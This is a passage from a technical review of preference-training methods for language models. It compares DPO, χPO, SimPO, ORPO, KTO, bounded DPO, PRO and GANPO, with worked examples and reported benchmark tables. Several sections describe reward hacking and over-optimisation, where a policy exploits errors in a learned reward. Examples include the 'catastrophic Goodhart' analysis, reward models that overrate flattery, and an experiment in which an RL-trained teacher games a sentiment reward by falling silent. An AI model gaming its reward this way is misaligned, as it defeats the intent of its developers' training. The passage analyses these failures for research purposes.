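| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which Huang and colleagues call the standard setting for DPO, the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. χPO is far better when training runs too long or β is too small. The test therefore supports the claim that χPO is more robust to poor settings but doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

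### Heavy-tailed reward error

χPO's guarantee requires bounded rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what a KL penalty can do when reward errors have no such limit. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is now the true quality of a response and X is the error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

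They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses and has a finite mean, some policy has an average learned reward as high as we like and a KL as close to zero as we like. One such policy gives a total probability of c/t to responses that score above a high threshold t. This raises the average reward by about c or more, and the KL is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P), where P is the reference probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table shows the KL for c = 10 with a heavy tail and with an exponential one.

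| Threshold t | Probability moved | KL if P = 1/t³ | KL if P = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the true quality V is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference model's average as the KL approaches zero. The policy then gets an enormous learned reward but is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising β doesn't remove the problem. The normalising constant in the RLHF solution is the average of exp(U/β), which is infinite at any β when U is heavy-tailed, so the objective has no maximum.

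The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary penalised training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL. A bounded reward prevents the problem, which is another argument for clipping scores. A chi-squared penalty would also block the construction if the error had finite variance. In the first row of the table, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the heavy tail.

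The same paper proves a result in favour of the KL penalty. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as β falls. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because the error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality. Only the first does, by giving more weight to higher-quality responses as β falls.

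Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is nonzero only for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Selecting for extreme learned rewards then mostly finds middling responses with large errors. (They say that average quality tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, but it still stops rising.)

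They also measured the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The measurements were also of the total score, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

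### When the reference model is only a prediction

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the weakness lies in the reference model. We might trust the people who produced its training data to avoid certain actions, but the model only predicts what they would do. Suppose they would never take some action, but the model is unsure and gives it a probability of 1%. The prediction is still excellent, since the KL from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the people.

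Their main theorem concerns an idealised reference model that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, with more weight on shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the data from before E equally well. The second hypothesis loses weight only because its program is longer, by the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward and the search for a high-reward policy.

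A policy that behaves this way after E therefore has a total KL of at most roughly that many bits, however long it continues and however safe the people were. More training data loosens this bound only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about unfamiliar situations, which correspond to out-of-distribution prompts, while Huang and colleagues' example is about unobserved responses to familiar prompts. The penalty still applies in the theorem's unfamiliar situations, but it compares the policy with a reference model whose predictions there are uncertain.

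No real model considers every computable hypothesis, so they ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model close to the state of the art at the time. Mixtral served as the reference model and played a student in a conversation. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, with a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

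With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget to start this pattern, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89%.

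In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the policy was silent at least as often, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the KL per token. They also argue that real teachers would fall silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰), so the policy is probably further from people than from Mixtral. They base that rate on their judgement about the training data and did not measure it. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can adopt a simple, unhuman pattern of behaviour within a small KL budget, but it doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple.

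They propose to keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with a pessimistic one, which would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The remaining probability would be the chance of asking a person for help. They also prove that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than using a KL penalty, because only reward-maximising actions would gain probability, even with a perfect reference model.

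If the true description of the people is among those hypotheses, the pessimistic model never gives an action a higher probability than they would. Any policy that stays within a given KL limit of this model therefore stays within the same limit of the people. The proof is short and sound, but nobody knows a practical way to compute such a model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

### Two successors from 2026

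The step from DPO to χPO works for many other penalties. Any function f defines a divergence, Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and under suitable conditions the matching loss replaces DPO's logarithm with the derivative of f. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that f need not be convex, although earlier work had required it. If the derivative of f has a limit at zero, the substitution works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

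They aim to reduce *likelihood displacement*, a fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training. They prove that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the compared responses, which supports the view that such losses leave unobserved responses undetermined. If some unobserved response has a reward at least as high as the compared ones, then at the optimum under that partial penalty, the probability of each compared response falls to at most c times its reference value. Here c is the point at which the penalty function f is smallest, which is 0.37 for DPO and 0.57 for χPO. They conclude that c must be at least 1 to prevent displacement, but they have not proved that this is sufficient. They choose f(z) = (log z)²/2, for which c is exactly 1.

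This method, SquaredPO, does not protect better against rare responses than the KL penalty. When a response's probability rises from one in a million to 10%, as in the example at the start of this section, SquaredPO's divergence is about 0.006, compared with 1.06 for the KL. SquaredPO weights each term by the reference probability, so a response that is rare under the reference policy adds almost nothing to the penalty, however common it becomes.

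Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and measured win rates against the original model.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the original model. Preferred responses still lost probability, though less than under DPO. The main evaluation used one dataset and one model, and training updated only a small set of added weights. Pipano and colleagues used DPO's usual settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

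Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply pessimism to the preference labels. Their method uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's past errors into a set of outcomes that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For pairwise data, it works as follows:

1. Train a first policy with DPO on part of the labelled data.
2. Use the rest to measure how much probability this policy gives to the labels people actually chose, and set a threshold from the results.
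3. For new pairs without labels, predict one winner if only one outcome passes the threshold. Otherwise, treat the pair as undecided.
4. Convert each prediction into a range of possible reward differences, and train the final policy for the worst case in that range.

If the settings imply that a predicted winner wins at least 75% of the time, the ideal margin for that pair corresponds to a 75% preference. A fixed label would instead push DPO's margin up without limit. For an undecided pair, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses. The pessimism covers only the candidate responses in the data, so it does not directly affect unobserved responses.

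Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the final policy's shortfall, assuming bounded rewards and a correct preference model. Their coverage condition still ranges over every policy in the class, so the bound is not a single-policy guarantee. In tests with Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses, the method picked the better of two responses 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for DPO, and its prediction sets were 2.8% smaller on average. Both gains are small, and neither figure measures how much probability the policy gives to harmful responses.

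### What stronger penalties give up

The main objection to a stronger penalty is that it also blocks good responses. A chi-squared penalty, like a KL penalty, is the same whether a rare response is harmful or the best answer. If the best answer has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model correctly scores it 1 and everything else 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives that answer more than 99% of the time under a KL penalty. Under χPO's penalty, it gives that answer at most about once in 48,000 responses.

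Huang and colleagues acknowledge the worry about excessive caution, but answer that chi-squared matches the uncertainty in the reward, so χPO can safely use a smaller β. In this example, however, the optimal χPO policy could give the best answer half the time only if β were about 0.000002 or less, and a β that small would let a mistaken reward have just as large an effect.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak for policies far from the reference model, because C(π) is always at least e raised to the KL. Fine-tuned policies often move tens of nats from the reference model. The smaller of the two summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained with HyPO had a KL of 27 nats, so its C(π) exceeds 500 billion. Guaranteeing under the theorem that χPO can match such a policy would require far more than 500 billion comparisons. The guarantee is more informative for targets close to the reference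 model, such as the best of 16 samples.

Liu and colleagues prove that their form of pessimism can also keep their method short of the best policy. In some problems, this happens no matter how many unlabelled examples the method receives, if the calibration data and settings stay fixed. Cohen and colleagues likewise accept that keeping a system close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

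New labels can avoid this trade-off. If people judge a rare response once the policy starts to produce it, the reward model can learn whether it is good, and the penalty is no longer needed to make up for the missing information. Huang and colleagues agree that fresh labels reduce over-optimisation, but say they are costly and often impractical to collect.

Another reply is that worst-case bounds need not describe typical reward models. The failure in Huang and colleagues' example requires a tie to break the wrong way, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the models they measured. But light tails don't by themselves make a KL penalty safe, because the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality. A reward model that overrates flattery or empty confidence violates that condition even if all its scores are modest. The protection a KL penalty gives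 in practice therefore depends on which responses reward models overrate, which can't be determined from the distribution of scores alone.

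## The view that other terms can replace or supplement the reference model

SimPO and ORPO, two well-known alternatives to DPO, have no reference model in their losses. Their developers argue that other features of training can keep the policy from going wrong. Other researchers keep the reference model but think DPO makes too little use of it, so they add terms to the loss. These two claims need separate evidence, because a term that improves DPO may not be able to replace the reference model.

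### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (*SimPO*, 2024) object that DPO's implicit reward does not match how a model generates text. A preferred response can have the higher implicit reward and still be less likely than the rejected one. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. The reference model also uses memory and computing time.

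SimPO scores a response y by its average log-probability per token, a(y) = log π(y)/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss on each pair is

−log σ(β·[a(preferred) − a(rejected)] − γ).

Without the division by length, pairs with a longer preferred response would push the policy to inflate the probability of long texts. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, the model wrote longer and worse answers. The *target margin* γ is a positive number that keeps the gradient strong until the preferred response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β nats per token. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

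SimPO did well on chat benchmarks. Starting from a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on open data, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Starting from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, it reached 32.1%, compared with 26.8% for DPO.

Neither the normalisation nor the margin keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and the same average log-probability at the start. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1, the gradient weight falls to 0.12 only after the log-odds between them have shifted by 240 nats, compared with 20 nats for DPO at β = 0.1. The margin makes the policy move further, whereas the IPO loss pushes the log-odds back once their shift exceeds its target.

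Meng and colleagues nonetheless report that SimPO has a low KL divergence from the reference model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects, and the tendency of large models to learn new things without losing old ones. A small learning rate and a short training run both help keep the policy near its starting point, which is the reference model, so SimPO still depends on that model.

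### What the loss optimises without a reference model

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) considers the case where the implicit reward is just β·log π(y). The loss then corresponds to maximising the reward r(y) plus β times the policy's *entropy*, the average of −log π(y), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The best policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which is the RLHF formula with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model.

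In the four-response example at β = 1, that policy gives A 53%, B 7%, and C and D 20% each. D, the harmful response, rises from 1% to 20% because it has the same reward as C and no other term in the objective distinguishes them. Ziegler and colleagues' bonus for varied output had the same flaw and produced gibberish.

Training on stored pairs does not necessarily end at that policy. If every response has its own logit and the two responses in a pair are equally long, SimPO, like DPO, changes only the logits of those two responses, so the ratio of C's probability to D's stays at 39 to 1.

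Because SimPO normalises by length, it can reduce its loss by moving probability from both responses to unobserved ones when the preferred response is longer than the rejected one. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the total log-probability of each falls by 10 nats. The average log-probability per token falls by 0.05 for the preferred response and 0.10 for the rejected one, so SimPO's loss goes down, while DPO's doesn't change. When the preferred response is shorter, SimPO can reduce its loss by moving probability from unobserved responses to both observed ones.

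### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne's odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from 2024, puts supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one loss. Write p(y) = exp(a(y)), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The loss is

−log p(preferred) − λ·log σ(log[p(preferred)/(1 − p(preferred))] − log[p(rejected)/(1 − p(rejected))]).

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. The second term raises the odds of the preferred response's average token relative to the rejected one's, and its gradient fades as the gap between the two odds grows. The supervised gradient persists until the preferred response's probability approaches 1, so the supervised loss still penalises a policy that makes both responses unlikely.

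ORPO trains the policy towards the preferred responses in the data. If another model wrote them, the policy moves towards that model, regardless of what the starting model would have generated.

### How much reference constraint DPO needs

Liu and colleagues also varied β in DPO, using two 7-billion-parameter models and a public preference dataset. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

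| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | Degenerate output |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 used for both models' public DPO versions, but the next value down was clearly worse for both models. At small β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously. The end-of-response token's probability fell the most, so responses grew longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole responses does little to prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

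They then removed the reference model from the loss and kept everything else. Mistral's best result was 12.84%, compared with 16.25% for DPO, and its average answer grew from 359 tokens to 745. This loss is SimPO without its length normalisation or margin, so the long answers support Meng and colleagues' case for normalising, but they don't show that SimPO needs a reference model.

The reference-free loss also worked best at β = 100. Liu and colleagues think the extra entropy prevented degeneration. Another likely reason is that at β = 100 the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the preferred response becomes slightly more likely than the rejected one, which would limit how far training separates the two.

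DPO at its best β also beat ORPO's published score of 14.7%, though ORPO had beaten DPO trained at β = 0.1. This comparison somewhat favours DPO, because Liu and colleagues chose the β that scored best on the benchmark they reported and did not retune ORPO.

Replacing the reference model with a stronger one gave mixed results. Mistral 7B reached 20.25% with Mistral's newer instruction-tuned model as the reference, but only 15.37% with Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, improved slightly to 11.17% with Llama 3 but fell to 7.85% with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained. When the two differ, the implicit rewards are not zero at the start, so the reference also changes how much weight DPO gives each pair. The gains therefore may not come from staying close to a better model.

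### Reference-free training since 2024

Later comparisons have mostly favoured SimPO. Two papers from 2026 trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both methods and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 48.3% for SimPO and 32.3% for DPO in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*. Sun (2026) found 44.0% for SimPO and 41.8% for DPO in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, although DPO had the higher raw win rate. DPO's score differs by more than nine points between the two papers, so the training set-up seems to matter about as much as the choice of method.

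The results differ when the policy trains on its own samples. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derived SimPO from the entropy objective, adding the normalisation and margin afterwards as practical fixes. They then used that objective online to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. In place of the KL penalty, they added a bonus of −(β/|y|)·log π(y) to each sampled summary's learned reward.

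- At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every size over-optimised, whatever the weight on entropy. Training with a KL penalty works well at this rate.
- At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved stably, but it did equally well with no entropy bonus.
- The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.
- The 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at 10⁻⁷.

Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the stable ones. An entropy bonus is larger for any text to which the policy assigns low probability, including nonsense. A KL penalty subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, so a text gains nothing from being unlikely under the policy if it is equally unlikely under the reference model.

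Each configuration ran only once, so the odd result for the middle size is hard to interpret. But the comparison supports the idea that SimPO's stability comes from its stored data and cautious training. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the dataset and the margin partly substitute for a reference model.

### Keeping the preferred response likely

Many supplements to DPO try to stop the preferred response from losing probability. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty inside the loss:

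−log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) − λ·max(0, −r̂(preferred))).

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Below that level, the gradient gives 1 + λ times as much weight to raising the preferred response's log-probability as to lowering the rejected one's.

In the four-response example, the policy that answers D 90% of the time gives A only 8.8%. With λ = 5 and β = 1, its loss on a label favouring A rises from 0.127 to about 4.1, so the penalty rules it out. But the policy (0.30, 0.041, 0, 0.659) keeps A at its reference probability and has a loss of 0.127, the same as the RLHF optimum, even though it gives the harmful response, D, 66%. The penalty restricts the policy even less for real texts. If the preferred response has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰, keeping it there leaves almost all the probability unconstrained.

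A simpler supplement adds the supervised loss, −α·log π(preferred), to the DPO loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that this term easily dominates. DPO pushes up the preferred response's log-probability with strength βw, and the supervised term does so with strength α. At the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised push is 20 times as strong at the start, when w = 0.5, and the ratio grows as w shrinks.

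### The supervised loss as an adversarial regulariser

There is a deeper argument for the supervised term. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derived it from a game between a policy and an adversary. The adversary picks a reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to a baseline. The policy maximises

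[average r under π] − [average r under the baseline] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The derivation has four steps:

1. Under suitable conditions, the order of play can be reversed, so that the adversary chooses r and the policy answers with the RLHF optimum for it, π_r. The first and third terms then add up to β·log Z.
2. By the DPO substitution, the baseline's average reward is β·log Z plus the baseline average of β·log(π_r/π_ref).
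3. The two β·log Z terms cancel, which leaves minus β times the baseline average of log(π_r/π_ref). Since π_ref is fixed, minimising this means minimising the supervised loss on baseline responses.
4. The adversary's other concern, fitting the comparisons, becomes the DPO loss.

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the adversary's problem is DPO plus a supervised loss on those responses. The adversary can lower the score of any unobserved response without fitting the comparisons less well, so the policy learns to avoid such responses. This is pessimism, the principle behind χPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues likewise prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only a target policy.

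The pessimism is severe enough to eliminate acceptable responses. In the four-response example with 88% of labels favouring A, the combined loss is smallest at A = 88%, B = 12% and C = D = 0. This removes the harmful response, D, but also C, an acceptable answer that the reference model gave 39% of the time. A policy trained briefly from the reference model will stop well before reaching this minimum, so α and the length of the run determine how much probability C keeps.

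### Reward distillation

Fisch and colleagues, whose counterexample showed what DPO can do with one label per pair, proposed *reward distillation* as a remedy. It first trains an ordinary reward model r and then fits the policy's implicit rewards to its scores by minimising

([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)])².

The target is a finite number, so unanimous labels no longer drive the policy to extremes, provided the reward model's scores stay moderate. The second stage also needs no labels, so developers can use any pair of responses that the reward model can score. If the loss is zero on every possible pair, the policy is the RLHF optimum for that reward model, but the loss does not constrain pairs left out of training.

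A pessimistic version uses several plausible reward models, with the reference model as the baseline. The same algebra as in the adversarial game then leaves β·KL(π_ref‖π_r). The method therefore looks for the policy closest to the reference model in forward KL among the RLHF optima for the plausible rewards.

Suppose one reward model scores D at 0 and another mistakenly scores it at 3. At β = 1, the forward KL is 0.28 for the first model's optimum and 0.39 for the second's, so the method selects the first and D stays rare. C keeps most of its probability too, because dropping it would raise the forward KL. But if all the reward models score D too high, the method has no better policy to select. Fisch and colleagues reported that using a family of reward models made training more robust to shifts in the preference labels.

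### Bounded DPO

Cho and colleagues trace DPO's trouble to the rejected response. Making it ever rarer can reduce the DPO loss without limit, whatever happens to the preferred response. Their *bounded DPO* replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture,

π_mix(rejected) = λ·π(rejected) + (1 − λ)·π_ref(rejected),

and leaves the rest of the loss alone. Since the mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)·π_ref(rejected), the loss can keep falling only if the preferred response becomes more likely.

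This also sets a lower bound on π(preferred). At the start, the ratio of π(preferred) to π_mix(rejected) equals the reference model's ratio. If the loss on the pair never rises, that ratio never falls, so π(preferred) is at least (1 − λ)·π_ref(preferred). In the four-response example with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the policy that answers D 90% of the time has a loss of 1.02, compared with 0.69 for the reference model, so training that only lowers the loss can't reach that policy.

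For a single pair with a fixed label, Cho and colleagues prove that the only optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1. This rules out DPO's bad minimisers, but the optimum is also very far from the reference model. As with the supervised term, how close the trained model stays to the reference model depends on when training stops.

They tested this in a deliberately harsh run, training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes through 1% of a public dataset. Under DPO, preferred and rejected responses both lost probability. The log of the total probability on the stored pair, log(π(preferred) + π(rejected)), fell steadily under DPO but stayed high and stable under bounded DPO. Adding the supervised loss drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model in KL divergence, while DPO-Positive and bounded DPO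 stayed close to it.

Because the pair's total probability fell, some probability must have moved to unobserved responses, but we can't tell from the total which ones. Cho and colleagues describe them as out-of-distribution and possibly irrelevant, yet some could be good paraphrases. The model was also trained for a hundred passes over very little data, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an ordinary run.

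Under more normal training, the methods scored as follows on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO + supervised loss | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

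Bounded DPO led every time, but by small margins, and each configuration ran once.

### Restoring the missing part of the regulariser

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* offers the clearest diagnosis of why DPO leaves probabilities undetermined. It splits the DPO loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that doesn't. For one pair, with z = r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) and a share p of the labels favouring y₁, the loss equals

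−(p − ½)·z + ½·[−log σ(z) − log σ(−z)].

The first part rewards the policy for following the majority. The second part is DPO's regulariser. It is smallest at z = 0 and grows as z moves away from 0, so it keeps the odds between the two responses near those of the reference model. The regulariser needs no labels, but DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where it does not change if both probabilities rise or fall by the same factor.

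The proposed remedy computes the regulariser over all possible responses. The paper proves that, if an optimum exists, every unobserved response has the same ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The ratio is higher for responses with more wins than losses and lower for those with more losses than wins. The probabilities of C and D would therefore stay at 39 to 1, as they do under RLHF when their rewards are equal.

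Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the practical method, PRO, combines the unobserved responses into one *hyper response*, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the stored responses. PRO treats each stored response as tied with the hyper response. This fixes the total probability of the unobserved responses but not how it is divided among them. The paper argues that this is tolerable because most unobserved responses start out extremely unlikely.

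For real texts, however, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under any ordinary policy. Its implicit reward is then about zero and has almost no gradient, and the paper's experiments set it to zero. The experiments therefore tested DPO plus a pull on each stored response towards its own reference probability. For a single fixed label, the loss is smallest when the implicit rewards are about +0.76 and −0.76. At β = 0.1, this means the preferred response's log-probability rises about 7.6 nats above its reference value and the rejected one's falls about 7.6 nats below. This stops the two from falling together, but it doesn't restrict the unobserved responses.

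The tested version of PRO worked well. With a Pythia model trained on dialogue data at β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed steady. With Mistral 7B, PRO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO. These results support anchoring the stored responses individually, but they don't test the theorem about unobserved responses.

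### Penalising the reference model's own answer

Sun adds a response that nobody compared. The method is called Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization and also uses the abbreviation DPOP, although it has nothing to do with DPO-Positive. It works as follows:

1. Before training, generate the reference model's *greedy* response to each prompt by always choosing the most likely next token.
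2. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on the stored pair.
3. If the policy still gives the rejected response a higher total probability than the preferred one, add a penalty that makes the greedy response less likely. The penalty's weight grows with the size of the error.

This does the opposite of a closeness penalty by pushing the policy away from an answer that the reference model favours. Sun reasons that the greedy answer may be a bad habit that the policy will keep unless training corrects it. But no judge has rated that answer, and the loss doesn't specify where its probability should go. Sun acknowledges the need to work out when such answers are harmful and when they are worth keeping.

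The length-corrected win rate was 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 41.8% and 66.9% for DPO. SimPO scored between the two on both models. Sun ranked different settings by this same benchmark, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. Answers also became longer. A long preferred response often has a lower total probability than a short rejected one, which can keep the penalty active even when the policy has learned the preference.

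### Matching hidden states

Jiang and colleagues object to using word probabilities to measure how close the fine-tuned model is to the reference model, because similar wording doesn't always mean similar meaning. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by only one letter. They instead compare the two models' final-layer *hidden states*, the internal vectors from which a model computes its next-token probabilities.

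Their method, GANPO, passes each stored response through the policy and the reference model. Two small discriminator networks, one for preferred responses and one for rejected responses, learn to tell the policy's hidden states from the reference model's. The policy then trains on its usual preference loss plus a term that makes its states harder to tell apart from the reference model's. Developers can add this term to DPO or SimPO, though SimPO would then need a reference model, which it normally does without.

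The hidden state at each position determines the probability of every next token, including tokens that the stored response doesn't contain. Matching states can therefore restrain departures from a stored text better than matching the probability of that text. But GANPO matches the overall distributions of states rather than the state at each position, and it never uses text that the policy generates.

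On AlpacaEval 2, GANPO raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points over DPO and SimPO. Jiang and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes sampling more random and produces more unusual responses. DPO's accuracy on IFEval fell by nearly 20%, while GANPO's fell less.

Closeness to the reference model may not explain these gains, since a plain squared-distance penalty on the hidden states scored slightly worse than DPO alone. The discriminators also learn to separate good responses from bad ones, so they may supply extra preference information. Jiang and colleagues add that GANPO may inherit any flaws in the reference model's representations.

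### KTO's baseline

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains a KL term that readers can easily mistake for a penalty. KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad. It maximises

λ_w·σ(r̂(good) − z) + λ_l·σ(z − r̂(bad)), where z is β times the reverse KL, averaged over prompts.

(Meng and colleagues print the second term with the opposite sign, which would make bad responses more likely.)

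KTO counts a response as a gain or a loss relative to z. Training treats z as a fixed number at each step, so no gradient acts to reduce the KL. If the policy drifts and z rises from 1 to 3, a good response needs an implicit reward of 3 to reach the midpoint of its curve, which can push the policy further from the reference model. Even if gradients did pass through z, it would not act as a consistent penalty, because a higher z lowers the term for good responses and raises the term for bad ones.

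The experiments in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* support this reading. During KTO training of the Pythia model, average answer length grew from 114 to 236 tokens and the win rate fell by 6.6%. The paper attributes this to the flat ends of the sigmoid. Once a good response has fallen far below z, its gradient nearly vanishes, so training can't easily recover it.

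### The objectives compared

The table describes only the losses and treats each response as a single choice. A "yes" in the last column means that moving probability from one unobserved response to another, such as from C to D, leaves the loss unchanged. Shared parameters and the starting point can still affect where the probability goes during training.

| Objective | Responses the loss touches | Where it compares policy and reference | Can probability move among unobserved responses at no cost? |
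|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | The policy's own samples | On those samples | No |
| HyPO | Stored pairs and the policy's own samples | On both | No |
| DPO, IPO, χPO | Stored pairs | On stored pairs | Yes |
| DPO-Positive | Stored pairs | On stored pairs, with a floor for the preferred response | Yes |
| DPO + supervised loss | Stored pairs | On stored pairs | Yes, but taking it from the preferred response has a cost |
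| Reward distillation (one reward model) | Any pairs that the reward model scores | On those pairs | Yes, outside those pairs |
| Bounded DPO | Stored pairs | On stored pairs | Yes |
| PRO, full regulariser | All responses | On all pairs of responses | No |
| PRO, as tested | Stored responses | On each stored response | Yes |
| DPO with Penalization | Stored pairs and the reference model's greedy response | On stored pairs | Yes, except to or from the greedy response |
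| GANPO added to DPO | Stored pairs | On stored pairs, in probabilities and hidden states | Yes, if hidden states on stored responses stay the same |
| KTO | Stored single responses | On stored responses, with the average KL as a baseline | Yes, because the baseline has no gradient |
| SimPO | Stored pairs | Nowhere | Yes |
| ORPO | Stored pairs | Nowhere | Yes, but taking it from the preferred response has a cost |

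## Where probability goes during training, and whether the shift does harm

Most of these losses don't change when probability moves among unobserved responses, but that doesn't determine whether training moves it, or where. Researchers often see likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses lose probability even while the policy gets better at separating them from rejected ones. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must gain. Researchers disagree about which ones gain and whether this does harm.

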